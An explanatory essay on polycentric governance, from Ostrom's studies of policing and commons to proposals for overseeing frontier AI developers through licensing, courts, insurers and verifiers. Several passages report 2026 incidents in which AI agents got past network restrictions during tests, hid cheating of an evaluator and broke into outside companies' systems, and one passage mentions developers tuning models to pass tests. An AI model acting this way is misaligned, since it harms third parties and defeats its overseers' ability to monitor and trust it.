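# Polycentric oversight of frontier AI developers by professional bodies, courts and insurers

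## What polycentric governance is, and whom it would govern here

Polycentric governance is an arrangement in which several formally independent authorities with overlapping jurisdictions act on the same matter under shared general rules. None of them has final authority over everything. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1960s to explain how American cities and suburbs functioned without a single metropolitan government, and later used it to study police forces, irrigation systems and forests. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of companies train the most capable models, and people disagree about whether those companies should be checked by one public authority or by several bodies, such as professional associations, courts, insurers and private verifiers, that also check one another.

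The term "polycentric" entered the study of government with *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961). Reformers held that big American metropolitan areas had "too many governments and not enough government". Counties, cities, special districts and state agencies served overlapping areas, and the reformers wanted to merge them into one large unit, sometimes nicknamed Gargantua. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren answered that nobody should call this pattern a disease before studying how the units behaved towards one another. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already used the term in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) for the way scientists, judges and traders adjust to each other without anyone directing them.

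### The parts of the definition

The "many centres" are bodies with the authority to make, apply or enforce decisions in their own right. Ten regional offices of one ministry are a single centre, because the minister can overrule all ten. In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom defined a monocentric system as one in which a single office holds an ultimate monopoly over the legitimate use of force, and a polycentric system as one in which many officials and bodies hold limited, fairly autonomous powers to determine, enforce and alter legal relationships. He allowed for mixtures of the two.

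Formal independence means that no centre takes orders from another. Ostrom observed that in a command structure, a superior could in the extreme case order one subordinate to destroy another. But a charter only establishes who may give orders. Ostrom and colleagues treated whether formally separate bodies act independently or depend on one another as a factual question to answer case by case.

Jurisdictions overlap when two or more centres may act on the same people or the same event. Vincent Ostrom argued, against reformers who saw overlap as waste, that the FBI does not simply duplicate the local police, since each offers a somewhat different service to a different public. Scale is another reason for overlap, because no single boundary suits every problem. Pasadena could not clear its own smog because the air carrying it covered much of southern California, while a city of three million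 people is poorly suited to planning one neighbourhood's playground.

The centres practise mutual adjustment instead of obeying a superior. They compete, sign contracts, copy one another and cooperate. After the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, Los Angeles County began selling municipal services to new cities on a large scale. It sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, at a stated price, and a city that disliked the terms could look for another supplier or do the work itself. Ostrom and colleagues thought that this pressure had made the county more responsive. They also saw a less healthy kind of adjustment, in which local officials avoided open conflict by negotiating in secret and keeping their disagreements quiet.

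The 1961 article contained little about shared rules, which Vincent Ostrom later considered a serious neglect. Traders in a market need no commander, but they need property rights and someone to enforce contracts. A polycentric system likewise needs general rules that bind every centre, including the centres that enforce them. Its members must also have some incentive to see the rules enforced, and an orderly way to change them when they stop working.

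Finally, polycentric systems have ways to settle conflicts. Water suppliers in southern California pumped from the same underground basins and took their disputes to the state courts, whose rulings came to set much of the region's water policy. Local governments liked courts because the parties framed the issues and the judge decided one case at a time. But local administrators knew that lawsuits could not produce more water, and to import some, the cities had to negotiate a new joint agency, the Metropolitan Water District. It was unclear from the start how much of a centre a polycentric system needs. In 1961 the three wrote of "central mechanisms" for resolving conflicts, while Vincent Ostrom's later reprint has "mediating mechanisms".

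Vincent Ostrom and his colleagues wrote that nobody could judge in advance whether a polycentric system or a single jurisdiction would do better. By 1972 Ostrom had named three conditions for a polycentric system to perform efficiently: its units must match the scale of the problems they handle, they must cooperate where joint action benefits them all, and some further arrangement must exist to resolve their conflicts. He and his colleagues were originally writing about services such as street sweeping and water mains, but a footnote to their 1961 article extends the concept to international affairs and "a variety of other situations".

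Polycentric governance differs from decentralisation in that each centre holds its powers in its own right, whereas a central government that hands tasks to local offices can take them back. Federalism is closer to polycentric governance, and Vincent Ostrom read the American constitution, with its separate states and its branches that can veto one another, as a polycentric design. But federalism divides power among governments, mostly by territory, while a polycentric system can also include markets, professions and private arbitrators whose authority covers a particular trade or dispute. A federal constitution also does not guarantee polycentric governance, because one group can capture every branch and level.

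A polycentric system can include a government, but Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, say it must have accepted rules. They exclude arrangements with many centres but no such rules, which may slide into violence. A peaceful order in which people keep common rules counts as polycentric even if no one holds a monopoly of force. On this view, a state is one possible source of the shared rules but not a requirement, although courts and licensing laws, which matter a good deal for AI, do depend on states.

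### The frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company also train large models. Chinese developers are close enough behind that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the wish to stay ahead of China as one limit on slowing AI development.

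These companies are an odd subject for a theory developed around towns and water basins, partly because there are so few of them. Only a handful of firms and states can obtain the clusters of specialised chips that training requires, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A fishery can survive one reckless boat, but in an industry of only a few companies, one company's decision can set the level of risk for everybody.

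Frontier AI developers are also rich. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company of that size can pay damages that would ruin a small firm. It also has investors who have bet on fast development, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect their money to create pressure against slowing down.

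Secrecy also makes oversight difficult. A warden can count fishing boats from the harbour wall, but AI developers train and test models on their own computers, and outsiders mostly learn what the company tells them. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got past network restrictions during training and security tests at OpenAI, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. An outside inspector with less access could hardly count on working it out sooner.

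In the same episode, the agents also compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had broken into the live systems of real organisations. The people harmed in such cases may have no dealings with the developer, whereas members of a fishing village who set a bad rule go hungry themselves. Ostrom and colleagues illustrated the problem with a city that discharges its sewage downstream of its own boundaries, where the people affected have no say in the decision.

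They called such harms spillovers, and thought them the hardest case for a polycentric system. A town that makes its factories pay for clean air puts them at a disadvantage against factories in the next town, so each town uses the others' inaction to excuse its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the frontier developers in nearly the same terms. They say each developer can slow its own work but not the others', and one that paused alone could lose its place without making the world safer. The answer in 1961 was that someone must be able to make one decision covering the whole problem, with sanctions if necessary, but this leaves open who that should be.

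Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This is true of evaluators but less so of courts, which can make a company pay after the harm and sometimes order it to stop.

### Four kinds of overseer

The professional bodies, courts and insurers that might oversee frontier AI developers already oversee more ordinary work, such as gas fitting. Suppose a fitter installs a gas boiler in a terraced house, the gas leaks, and the explosion wrecks the house next door.

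Under professional licensing, the law reserves certain work for people whom a professional body has licensed, and the body can expel them. An expelled gas fitter, for example, may no longer fit boilers for anyone, even if she changes employer. An AI engineer under such a rule would risk her career by approving an unsafe model, whatever her employer wanted.

A court can award damages. The neighbour never hired the fitter, so he has no contract to sue on and must rely on tort liability, the legal duty to pay people one has wrongfully harmed. He needs standing, the right to bring a case before a court, which his wrecked house gives him and which a merely anxious resident across town would probably lack. (People also use the word more loosely, for any body's recognised power to demand information or impose a sanction.)

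The neighbour's usual claim would be negligence. He must show that the fitter owed him a duty to take care, that she fell short of it, and that her lapse caused his loss. The standard of care is the level of caution the court requires of someone in her position. A competent fitter tests the joints before turning on the gas, so if this one skipped the test she was negligent, even if she was new to the job or in a hurry. If she ran every test that a competent fitter runs, and the leak came from a flaw in the pipe that no test would have caught, the neighbour's claim fails.

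Under strict liability he would win, because the fitter would owe him for the harm she caused whether or not she was careless. He would still have to prove that her boiler caused it. Legal systems tend to reserve this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and many apply a version of it to defective products. The choice of rule matters more for AI than for boilers, because judges can ask any experienced fitter what careful work looks like, while training a frontier model has much less settled practice for them to consult.

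The neighbour may win the lawsuit and still not get enough money to replace the house. If the fitter owns only a van and some tools, she is judgment-proof, meaning she has too few assets to pay what the court could award, so the threat of damages deters her less. Even a very large company is judgment-proof if the harm is big enough.

Insurance fills some of the gap. The fitter pays a regular premium, and the insurer pays the neighbour when a claim comes. Insurance also creates moral hazard, since a fitter who knows that someone else will bear the loss may take less care. Insurers respond by charging careless fitters more, inspecting their work and attaching conditions to the policy. Regulation by insurance is the idea that these practices can reduce harm much as a regulator would. The insurer's strongest power is to refuse cover, because a fitter without insurance gets no work where the law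 or the customer requires it. Fitters who find commercial cover too expensive might set up a mutual insurer, which they would own together. They would share their losses, so each would have a reason to care how the others worked.

All this depends on the insurer knowing roughly what the odds are. For boilers, insurers can estimate them from a long record of claims. A blast that levelled a whole district would be a tail risk, a very unlikely event with extremely large losses, and past claims are little help in estimating how often one would happen or what it would cost. Many of the worst outcomes people fear from AI are tail risks.

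Finally, a verifier can withhold a certificate. An inspector independent of the fitter tests the boiler, and the gas company will not connect the house without the inspector's signature. For AI, some have proposed independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses to assess whether developers meet set safety outcomes. Legislators can give a certificate more weight by attaching a safe harbour, which is legal protection from some liability for those who meet a stated standard. The fitter with a valid certificate might then owe the neighbour less or nothing.

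A leaking boiler can involve the fitter's licensing body, her insurer, an inspector and a court. Each can act without the others' permission, but they take account of each other's decisions. A judgment against the fitter may lead the licensing body to open a hearing and the insurer to raise her premium. The insurer may require the inspector's certificate before it offers cover, and a judge may accept the same certificate as evidence that she took care. If the inspector was wrong, the insurer and the judge may be wrong too.

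## The case that many overlapping authorities can oversee AI better than one

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who worked on polycentricity with her husband, Vincent, spent about fifty years studying whether several authorities do worse than one. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Her followers can accept a role for the state, but they argue, largely from fieldwork, that order doesn't have to come from a single office. They hold that people who deal with a problem every day know things about it that a distant official cannot, and that rules work better when those people help write them. They also think one overseer may catch what another misses.

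### Police departments around Indianapolis

National commissions in the 1960s and 1970s wanted to abolish most of America's small police departments because they believed large ones did better work for less money. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues began testing this in 1970, and *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes the results. Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence were small cities next to Indianapolis, with 12,000 to 16,000 residents and 18 to 25 police officers each. Each bordered a neighbourhood with similar houses and living conditions that the Indianapolis police, a force of more than 1,100, patrolled. All six areas were white and middle-class. The researchers surveyed residents, partly because departments record crime differently and can adjust their own records.

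The big department did no better than the small ones on any measure of service. Residents of its neighbourhoods had suffered more crime, and when they called the police, help came more slowly and less often. The result on cost was unclear. The researchers estimated that the small cities, which got better service, also spent more, at $12.76 per resident compared with the $10.72 Indianapolis spent in its three neighbourhoods.

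Colleagues who repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville got the same result on quality. They also checked whether small departments were popular because they were lenient with locals, and found that police stopped residents about equally often in both kinds of place. In Chicago, the city police spent roughly fourteen times as much per resident as the police in two poor Black villages nearby, but the city's residents reported no better treatment. A larger study of 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis gave mixed results. Departments with 11 to 76 officers did best on several measures. For example, 79 percent of their neighbourhoods scored above average for fast response, compared with 33 percent for departments with ten officers or fewer and 9 percent for those with 436 or more. But residents served by the large departments were the least likely to know someone the police had mistreated.

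Ostrom's team then studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that the best size for an agency depended on the task. Policing was more efficient where many departments did the street work, and also where only a few bodies ran radio systems and crime laboratories.

Ostrom's police studies are good evidence against merging all authorities into one, but weaker evidence that authorities can check one another. In the 80 areas studied, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, so the studies mostly compared small units with large ones. No one measured whether several departments could restrain a rich company that resisted. Later evidence is also mixed. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing, which Ostrom's findings had supported, was generally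 ineffective once it spread, and attributes this to strategic manoeuvring between federal, state and local agencies.

### Groundwater, pastures and canals

Ostrom's work on water is closer to the problem of AI oversight, because many parties could damage the same resource. Her 1965 dissertation was about the West Basin, a groundwater basin near Los Angeles. Cities, farms and companies pumped from it faster than rain refilled it, and seawater began to seep in. Erik Nordman explains that no town had a reason to cut back while its neighbours kept pumping. By 1946 the water managers understood that none of them could fix this alone.

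The pumpers met in a private water association, fought in court and went to the legislature for a special district to replenish the water. In a passage reprinted in Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014), Ostrom wrote that the first steps came "in the shadow of a court order" but that the pumpers set the limits themselves. The first West Basin agreement did not cut pumping enough. The neighbouring Central Basin had more time because less of it touched the sea, and it had two earlier settlements to copy. In 1965 the holders of 75 percent of its water rights signed an agreement. According to *Governing the Commons*, compliance was very high in all these basins because a neutral monitor published annual reports that would expose anyone who cheated.

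Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) brought together cases of what she called common-pool resources, such as pastures and fisheries, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for the others. Many economists expected users to ruin such resources unless someone privatised them or a government took over. Ostrom described communities that had managed them for centuries without either. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a forester marks the trees that may be cut, and households cut and stack the timber together, then draw lots for the stacks. Farmers on two of Valencia's canals wrote down their water rules in 1435, when some of the customs were already old.

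She also described failures. The chapter *Analyzing institutional failures and fragilities* covers fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, in Turkey, who never agreed on rules and ended up with too many boats and little profit. Fishers at Alanya, also in Turkey, did agree. Groundwater users in San Bernardino County kept overdrawing their basin, although it lies in the same state as the successes. SuperSummary, a study guide to the book, also lists a fishery and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka and inshore fisheries in Nova Scotia among the failed or fragile cases. So independent bodies and access to courts do not guarantee that people will organise.

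Ostrom's group coded 47 irrigation systems, which allow a rough comparison. Of the 25 that farmers ran, 18 (72 percent) performed well. The draft of her Nobel lecture gives two inconsistent figures for the twelve government-run systems, seven (58 percent) and 40 percent, but both are lower than the farmers' rate. In laboratory games, eight players who could not talk to each other took even more from a shared pool than a theory of pure selfishness predicted. When they could talk, they took less and earned more, even though nobody could enforce a promise.

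### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for the particular rules that made a commons last. She gave up, because the rules varied too much: her group found 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who could use a resource. What the lasting cases shared was more general, and she called these features design principles:

1. Clear boundaries: people know who may use the resource and where it ends.
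2. Fit: the rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: the people who watch for cheating are users or answer to users.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, close to home.
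7. The right to organise: outside governments let users make their own rules.
8. Nested enterprises: in large systems, small governing bodies sit within larger ones, each handling problems of its own scale.

Ostrom's findings on monitoring were surprising because theorists had assumed that nobody would do it, since the watcher does the work and everyone shares the benefit. She found that good rules made watching take almost no effort. When farmers take turns with canal water, the next farmer is already waiting and will notice if the one before him runs over. Communities that appointed guards gave them a reason to work. Spanish guards kept part of the fines, and the mounted "detectives" who patrolled Japanese village forests kept the sake they took from trespassers. Users could also fire a lazy guard, and they kept watching the guards and each other, so one missed offence did not bring the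 system down.

Monitors also benefit from learning whether others follow the rules. Most people will follow a burdensome rule if they believe that most others do, but nobody wants to be the only one. Someone who checks the canal and finds no cheating knows that it is safe to keep obeying. As more recent evidence, Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) cites an analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries. Local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor other harvesters, and the forests they monitored were in better condition.

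Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom at first. Economists who study crime say that a penalty must outweigh the gain from the offence, yet the first fine in many of the communities she studied was too small to do that. She concluded that it works mainly as information. The offender learns that people noticed, and everyone else learns that cheats get caught. A small first penalty also makes allowance for people who break a rule out of real need. A detective in the Japanese village of Hirano once found thirty people, some of them heads of leading households, cutting poles in the closed forest because the headman had set the opening date too late to save their vegetables. The village had them make a donation to the school. For people who kept offending, penalties rose as far as banishment.

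Valencia is the clearest example of nested enterprises. Seven of its canals each have a farmers' association that elects an official, called a syndic, to run the canal and fine offenders. On Thursdays the syndics meet as a water court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers, and the syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision. The court applies the rules of that canal's association. The same syndics may then meet as a second body to decide matters that no canal can settle alone, such as what to do in a drought.

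Ostrom called her list of principles speculative in 1990, and others have tested it since. Michael Cox coded 33 papers and found that 73 percent supported the principles moderately or strongly, while one strongly contradicted them. He and two colleagues later reviewed over 100 studies and found that two-thirds supported the claim that lasting systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. But the communities in Ostrom's book had between 50 and 15,000 members, and each depended heavily on a resource within a single country.

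### From villages to the climate

In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), Ostrom argued that cities, states and companies could act at once to limit greenhouse gases and learn from each other's attempts. Many experts thought that only an enforceable global treaty could limit emissions. She agreed that the world needed a treaty, but argued that waiting for one maximised the risk for everyone. By 2010, more than 1,000 American mayors had pledged to cut emissions, and ten eastern states were auctioning permits to power companies. Local action can also bring its own benefits. Insulation, for example, lowers a family's heating bill whatever the neighbours do.

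Elinor Ostrom wrote that polycentric systems were "not a panacea" and listed problems with their use in climate policy. Factories could move to places with weaker rules. Inspectors could be incompetent. A study of 93 carbon-saving projects found that in most cases the consultants who certified them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Companies could also game the rules. Some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerant, and a few appeared to produce the gas mainly to destroy it. Similarly, an AI developer could move its training abroad, hire an undemanding verifier, or tune a model to pass a test.

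### The Cosmos Institute's argument about AI

The Cosmos Institute, which funds and teaches technologists, applied Ostrom's ideas to AI in its 2026 essay *When Decentralization Fails*. The essay rejects a single regulator, because the AI companies could capture it. It also rejects handing AI to "communities", because nobody can say which communities those are or how they would pay for the computers. It draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited the United States in the 1830s and admired its many overlapping associations. Each association had a claim on part of a person's life, and anyone mistreated by one could appeal to another.

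The essay's main claim is that a central regulator cannot gather in advance the knowledge needed to judge AI tools, because that knowledge comes only from using them in practice. Oncologists, for example, learn whether a tool is good at planning cancer treatment by using it on patients. The Cosmos Institute concludes that doctors' professional bodies should govern AI in medicine, and that other institutions should do the same in their own fields. Most of these institutions already exist and have powers they can use. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify clinics that rely on unsafe tools, a malpractice insurer can charge more to doctors who ignore professional norms, and a hospital's purchasing officer can buy a different product. Developers would then have to satisfy "many masters" rather than just one.

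This would also work without a new law, which matters when legislatures are slow. But it depends on professions being willing to protect the public, and Ostrom had doubts about that. Ostrom and Whitaker warned in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* that making a police force more professional could shield it from outside criticism. In Los Angeles, where the police department was famously professional, citizens made 121 complaints of excessive force in 1964. The department upheld 21 and imposed the prescribed penalty in none. Doctors may do better, but a professional body's knowledge does not by itself make it answerable to patients.

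The Cosmos Institute concedes that some problems need coordination by one or more states. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and protecting the weights of frontier models, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. It also accepts that checks on how people use AI, however many there are, won't change the fact that a few companies build the strongest models. Its case is therefore mostly about use, whereas much of the worry about frontier developers concerns what happens before anyone can buy the product. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems did so before any sale, so a hospital could not have prevented the break-in by refusing to buy.

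### Do Ostrom's conditions hold for frontier AI?

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies the eight principles to data, computing power and models that people hold in common. Frontier developers own theirs privately, so the shared resource in their case has to be safety, which everyone depends on and each developer can reduce by taking risks.

| Principle | In the lasting commons | Among frontier developers | Does it hold? |
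|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Japanese villages kept a list of households with rights | The developers are few and easy to name, but they work in several countries and their mistakes can hurt anyone | For developers, not for victims |
| Fit | Spanish farmers who got the most water paid the most | Developers and investors keep the profits while strangers bear part of the risk | No, unless courts or insurers shift the cost back |
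| Collective choice | Canal farmers elected their officials | Professions and buyers can set terms for use, but have little say over training | For use only |
| Monitoring | The next farmer waited beside the canal | Developers train and test models on private computers | Only where a law or contract gives access |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties ran from a little sake to banishment | Buyers, insurers and courts can increase the pressure, if the first serious failure is survivable | For ordinary harms |
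| Conflict resolution | Valencia's court sits weekly, without lawyers | Lawsuits are slow and expensive | Poorly |
| Right to organise | Governments left local rules alone | Professions and insurers have legal recognition already, while new verifiers would need it | Mostly |
| Nested enterprises | Canals sat under a joint tribunal | Professions, firms and national governments exist, but no authority covers every developer | The top layer is missing |

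The row about who bears the consequences is the hardest to fill. Ostrom's farmers both made the rules and lived with the results. If AI developers are the "users" in Ostrom's sense, they should write the rules, but outsiders would suffer much of the harm. If the users are doctors, lawyers and other customers, they suffer when a tool fails in their own field, but they do not control how the developer trained it.

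Monitoring is also difficult, for a related reason. Rival developers have a motive to watch each other, like the farmer waiting his turn, but they cannot see into each other's data centres. They can still learn from what others disclose. Anthropic searched its own test records after the incident at OpenAI, which is the kind of mutual learning Ostrom hoped for. It also helps that developers are few and can talk to each other, as the players in her experiments did. But those players learned the group's total after every round, and developers have no equally reliable figure for how much risk their rivals are taking.

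Small failures sometimes come before large ones. The 2026 break-ins were warnings, and a system of graduated sanctions could have responded with a modest penalty, more inspection, and tougher conditions after a second case. But warnings help only if people recognise them, and OpenAI's own engineers were slow to do so. A village can respond leniently to a first offence because one offender rarely destroys a forest, but no one knows whether the worst AI failure would follow a series of milder ones.

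Much of Ostrom's case still holds for AI in everyday use. Doctors see a diagnostic tool's mistakes, which usually affect one patient at a time, and hospitals can switch tools. For training and for catastrophic risk, three of the conditions that made the commons she studied work are weak or missing: users who suffer from their own bad rules, easy monitoring, and time to learn from small mistakes. Some outside body would have to force access to information and make developers bear costs, much as a court backed the Californian pumpers. That body would not need final authority over everything, but without it the other authorities would have little information to act on.

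Another objection is that AI's overseers may not want it to succeed. One of the Cosmos Institute's readers pointed out that Ostrom's communities both used the resource they managed and wanted to preserve it. Taxi drivers, by contrast, might use their standing as experts to declare self-driving cars unsafe because they fear losing their jobs. Radiologists or lawyers could do the same with AI in their fields. A profession that can ban its competitor has a reason to find fault with it, and the profession's expertise makes its objections harder for outsiders to question.

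The best reply starts with Ostrom's monitors, who were self-interested too. The waiting farmer watched closely because he wanted the other man's water. Valencia dealt with this by letting interested parties complain but not judge. A polycentric system can do the same with AI. Radiologists may report that a tool misses tumours, but a hospital that wants shorter queues, an insurer with claims data and a court can each test what they say. Many professionals also gain from tools that work, so they are not simply rivals. This reply is convincing where the other bodies have their own evidence and the power to disagree. It fails where the law lets a profession decide alone. It also doesn't address the opposite danger, raised by another reader, that an overseer will probably learn not to refuse a developer if refusing would lose it its income.

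## The view that AI engineers should be a licensed profession

The Cosmos Institute would have doctors, lawyers and other existing professions judge AI from the buyer's side. Some legal scholars would intervene earlier, by licensing the people who build the models. An engineer may see a flaw months before anyone outside the company, but she currently answers mainly to her employer.

### Sharma's proposal

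Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, gives the most detailed licensing plan in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). She blames harmful AI on bad decisions by engineers who don't know better or whose employers push them to hurry. She begins with the AI tools that developers rushed out for COVID-19 in 2020, some in four weeks. A review of 731 such systems found only five that predicted patients' outcomes adequately in sound studies. Another review judged none of 62 fit for use on patients, although hospitals were already using such tools. Sharma wants basic errors in such work to count as malpractice.

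Congress would first create a licensing board. American states usually license professions, but Sharma prefers a single federal board because AI products cross state lines easily. The federal government already licenses pilots and nuclear reactor operators. Practising engineers and members of the public would sit on the board.

The board would then decide who needs a licence. Sharma is sure that training a model counts as AI engineering, but she leaves open whether compiling the training data or testing the finished model does. She would keep the definition out of the statute so that the board could change it or create several grades of licence, much as medicine now lets nurse practitioners do work that only doctors once did. People in research laboratories and open-source projects would need no licence. Sharma reasons that they are not building products for the public, just as a scientist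 who studies a new treatment in the laboratory is not practising medicine.

It is unclear whether this exemption would apply to frontier developers' work on a model in the months before they sell it. The 2026 break-ins happened during that period, in training and testing. Sharma's definition suggests that the work is commercial engineering and needs a licence, because the company means to sell the result. But if the board treated it as exempt research, the law would not require a licensed engineer to be involved. The board's choice would therefore decide whether her scheme covers the most dangerous work.

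The board and the professional associations would write technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the manual psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, field-testing draft criteria and taking public comments. She calls existing AI standards "threadbare" by comparison. New engineers would have to complete accredited university courses, which would need to cover safety and ethics, and then show they were competent.

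Discipline would begin with a complaint from a colleague or a member of the public, for example that an engineer never checked her training data for private information. The board would investigate and could hold a formal hearing, with a right of appeal. Its penalties would range from extra training, fines and probation to suspension and loss of the licence, a scale similar to Elinor Ostrom's graduated sanctions. The complainant would not need standing to sue, so the board could act on a careless decision that had not yet hurt anybody.

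The licence would also help engineers refuse unsafe orders. Sharma compares them with doctors, whom a hospital cannot order to see twice as many patients in a day if that would mean treating patients negligently. An engineer told to skip a safety test could likewise answer that doing so would be malpractice, and an employer that insisted would risk being liable too. Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers another reason not to issue the order. She also imagines the profession deciding that nobody should publish the weights of highly capable models. Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, could not then make its engineers release the weights of highly capable ones.

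An engineer who refuses an order today can expect her manager to find someone else to carry it out. Under Sharma's scheme, the replacement would also need a licence and would risk losing it by complying. This is the main advantage of a profession over individual conscience, but it depends on the profession having a rule that clearly forbids the order.

### Choi, the Dublin group and BCS

Bryan Choi, another law scholar, had made a narrower proposal in *Software as a Profession* (2020), that courts treat software engineers as professionals when someone sues them. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole industry's habits are careless. In a malpractice case, it must defer to what competent members of the profession customarily do, as explained by experts. Choi thought this suited software because some failures are unavoidable even when engineers work well. The standard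 would protect careful engineers as well as expose careless ones to liability. But if every developer skips the same precaution, skipping it becomes customary, and the standard would protect them all.

According to Sharma, Choi doubts that the professional standard suits AI engineers, because their field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma concludes instead that a licensing body would force engineers to agree on some. She also notes that American courts have refused to recognise computer malpractice because programmers have no licensing laws and no binding code of ethics. If she is right, Choi's more modest reform may first require something like Sharma's.

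NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023), three computer scientists at University College Dublin, propose a narrower licensing scheme in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*. Most programmers would not need a licence, but the law would require a member of a new profession, with the working title "AI Architect", to sign off certain AI systems at set points in their development and use. The architect would check that the team had examined its data and followed good practice, and would explain the system's decisions to the people it affected.

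The architect's professional duties would rank above her duties to her employer, as they already do for in-house solicitors. If the company dismissed her for doing her professional duty, she could claim wrongful dismissal, whereas a company today can abolish the job of an "ethical lead" it finds troublesome. She would also carry insurance, so that compensation for people she harmed would not depend on her savings. NiFhaolain and colleagues counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland and found that 69 of them require such insurance, all in work that can damage people's health, safety or rights.

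*AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a September 2026 speech in Edinburgh by Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT. She compared AI with medicine, law and architecture, where societies created qualifications and codes after learning what harm untested expertise could do. She focused mostly on assurance, the work of checking whether an AI system is safe and does what its supplier says. BCS leads a consortium, set up with the British government, that is trying to lay the foundations of an assurance profession. In a BCS survey, four out of five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification.

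Logan asked for standards, independent scrutiny and "regulation where it is needed", which falls short of a law against unlicensed AI work. Her assurers would also be more like the Dublin group's architect than like Sharma's engineer, because they would examine systems that other people had built.

### What happened when states licensed software engineers

In June 1998 the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a branch of engineering that it would license. No exam existed yet, so the board licensed people based on long experience.

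The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists, opposed licensing in May 1999. Its council thought the idea premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. The council expected the public to take a licence as a promise that the holder could produce dependable software, and it did not think anyone in the field knew enough to promise that. The other large society, the IEEE Computer Society, disagreed and helped to create a national exam in the United States, which candidates could first sit in 2013. The national council of engineering licensing boards dropped the exam after April 2019, having held it five times for a total of 81 candidates. The country had more than a million software developers.

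The licence was close to voluntary. Most states, including Texas, do not require a licence from engineers who only develop their own employer's products, so a programmer at a software company gained little by sitting the exam. The episode therefore did not show how a compulsory licence would have worked, but it does show that employers did not value the credential when they could do without it. It also shows that one broad exemption can leave a licensing law with hardly anyone to license, which is a reason to worry about Sharma's exemption for research.

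NiFhaolain and colleagues describe how, in 2023, every Canadian province and territory reserved the title "software engineer", but each regulated the work itself differently. The national body for the engineering regulators found this troublesome because software engineering overlaps with the software development that many other people do. Alberta opened the title to technology workers at the end of that year. Anyone who tries to license "AI engineers" will also have to distinguish their work from that of other developers, in a field where job descriptions change faster.

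### Objecting without a profession

Two resignations in 2026 show what AI company employees can do without a professional licence. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left the industry in September after three years spent at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

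Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Hubinger stayed in his job, so two colleagues who broadly agreed about the danger reached opposite conclusions about what to do.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he said that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as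 the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and monitoring its models better.

Both men were heard publicly, and Hubinger's answer gave outsiders an unusually frank view of what a senior researcher believed. But resigning uses up an employee's influence, because the company can hire a replacement and the person who left can no longer see what it is doing. Under the Dublin proposal, an engineer in a job like Robinson's might have had to sign off before each launch, and could have refused without losing the job.

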